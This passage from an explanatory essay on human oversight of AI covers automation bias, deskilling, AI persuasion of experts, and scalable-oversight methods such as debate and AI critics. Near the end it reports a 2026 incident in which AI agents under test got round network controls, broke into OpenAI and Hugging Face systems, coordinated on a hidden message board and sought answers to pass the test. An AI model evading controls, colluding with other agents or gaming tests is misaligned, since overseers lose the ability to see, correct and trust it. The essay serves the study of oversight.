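When given bad advice, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners. Specialist skill clearly helped, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A real product would presumably make fewer mistakes, but each one might be harder to catch because users would have less reason to be on guard.

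Supervisors can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent on a set of cases, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored or overlooked much of what it got right. Training may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seem to have gained more from AI when they had learned how to use it.

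### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Researchers have been able to test Bainbridge's point about practice on doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors look for polyps in the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without AI, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

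The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Their last figure was not significantly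 different from their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so the trial did not clearly show that they had learned anything from AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a serious loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies also measured different situations, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. But a supervisor who has to take over from AI without warning is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because she was relying on it until that moment.

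### When the system argues better than its supervisor

An overseer who notices a problem may still let the AI talk her out of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with either a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

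The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |

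In the most direct test of training, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could question it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Restricting the AI therefore did more to close the gap than coaching the debaters, which is consistent with the hierarchy of controls.

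The experiment is limited evidence about oversight because it trained the persuaders and not the listeners, so it cannot show whether a trained overseer would resist persuasion. AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. In another part of the study, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but the donations came out of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor discount donations that small.

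It is more troubling for oversight that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. An overseer's impression of whether a system is being honest may therefore be very unreliable.

### Tools for a weaker judge

People sometimes judge work they could not have done themselves. Most people can check a finished sudoku much faster than they can solve one. A jury can decide between two opposing engineers because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers who work on "scalable oversight" want to give similar help to people who supervise AI.

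Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose an official wants to know whether a 500-page engineering report shows that a bridge is safe.

1. Two AI systems read the report. One argues that the bridge is safe and the other that it is not.
2. The critic picks what it thinks is the weakest point, for example that a table on page 312 assumes the wrong grade of steel.
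3. The defender answers that point, perhaps by citing a change of steel on page 40.
4. They continue until they disagree about something the official can check, such as what page 40 says.
5. She looks it up and names a winner. Developers can use such verdicts to train the systems, so that both learn to make arguments that survive attack.

If an answer rests on 1,000 steps and each exchange halves the number in dispute, ten exchanges narrow the dispute to a single step. Irving and his co-authors made a similar point with the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can confirm answers to problems in a class called NP if one adviser gives her a short proof. If two perfect debaters argue in front of her, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. The method depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

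That assumption can fail. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that an honest debater knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. The debater then can't tell the judge which half of the argument to look at, so the halving stops working.

Experiments with human judges are mostly encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about stories they had not read but the debaters had. Judges who heard a debate were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters, and judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. When Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested disputed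 claims about COVID-19, debate did better than a single AI adviser by about ten points, though it helped people who were sceptical of mainstream views less than others.

In the story experiments, the judges lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who spent an hour with the story could have answered the questions, and a quotation from it could settle a dispute. For a claim about a new drug or a million lines of software, there may be no passage that settles the dispute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, which also can't be settled by a quotation. It found some support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but left open whether this will hold for highly capable AI.

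In AI-assisted evaluation, one system does the work, another lists possible faults and where to find them, and a person checks the list before deciding. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

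The researchers who ran the trial in Pakistan have since tested such help on doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, with serious errors planted in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, and a rating and a traffic-light signal for each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Both groups had AI training, so the gain came from the added signals. Bad advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the first trial, and if it lowered them about as much here, the signals recovered roughly half the loss.

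The traffic light would help less if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Models trained on similar data may well share the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, but the trial used errors that people had planted.

Doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A hospital could set its software to show the suggestion only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, and this would require no training.

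### When the gap in ability grows

Better debaters seem to help the judge as long as both sides improve. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more skilled, but worse when a single adviser was more skilled. Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. So a judge may still be able to supervise more capable systems if two equally capable systems check each other.

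The results are worse when the honest side is weaker. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models play games in which one tries to get away with something and a less capable one tries to stop it. They measured ability in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. They estimated that oversight across a gap of that size would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time when the task was to find a hidden flaw in computer code. The estimated success rates fell further as the gap widened.

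No people took part in these games, and a chess-style score is a rough measure of general ability. Still, the difference between the debate and code results suggests that whether supervision works depends on the task as well as on the gap in ability.

Engels and colleagues also considered chains, in which people supervise a modest system, which supervises a slightly better one, and so on. The gap in ability at each link is then small, but the chain works only if every link works. If each of five links works 90 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the chain works only 59 per cent of the time. It would work less often if the AI systems in it sided with one another.

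### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated against the wishes of very expert supervisors. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. They were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, Fortune (2026) reported, and showed no sign of trying to do damage.

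OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security news site CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research systems more than two months earlier. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the activity and asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials involved, and realised that its own models had carried out the attack only after learning that the credentials had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended.

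The agents produced too much material for any one person to review. Fortune describes a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, of how the agents had worked together on a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 29 weeks of full-time work.

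OpenAI's response relied mainly on containment and automatic monitoring. The plan of action in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers tighter network access, confined execution, automated security tests, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central team for handling incidents. The plan's headings include the training of models but not of people.

OpenAI also paused part of its training of new models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got round internet restrictions again. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

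These pauses show that OpenAI still had authority over its systems in one important respect, since its staff could stop what was happening once they knew about it. The failures in July were in noticing what was happening and in acting on what people had noticed.

### What more training could fix

Training can probably reduce some of those failures. Staff can learn which early signs to report and rehearse what to do when a test gets out of hand, much as reactor crews rehearse emergencies. But the report also says that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company knew how to build these safeguards but had not used them in its research. Lack of knowledge was not the problem at Davis-Besse either, where engineers knew that acid corrodes steel.

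Training can do little when an AI system produces more work than people can check. A system with a time horizon of 16 hours can do two days' worth of skilled work in a single run, and a company may start thousands of runs at once. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions an hour and its overseer can check 20 of them, chosen at random. If she recognises 40 per cent of the harmful actions she checks, she catches 0.8 per cent of all harmful actions. A course that doubles her recognition rate raises that to 1.6 per cent.

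If a filter picks the 20 actions for her, and they include nine in ten of the harmful ones, she catches 36 per cent of the harmful actions without the course and 72 per cent with it. The training raises her catch rate by 45 times as much with the filter as without it. But she must still be able to recognise harm in the actions the filter picks. If the system's work is too advanced for her to judge better than chance, the filter shortens her list without helping her understand what is on it.
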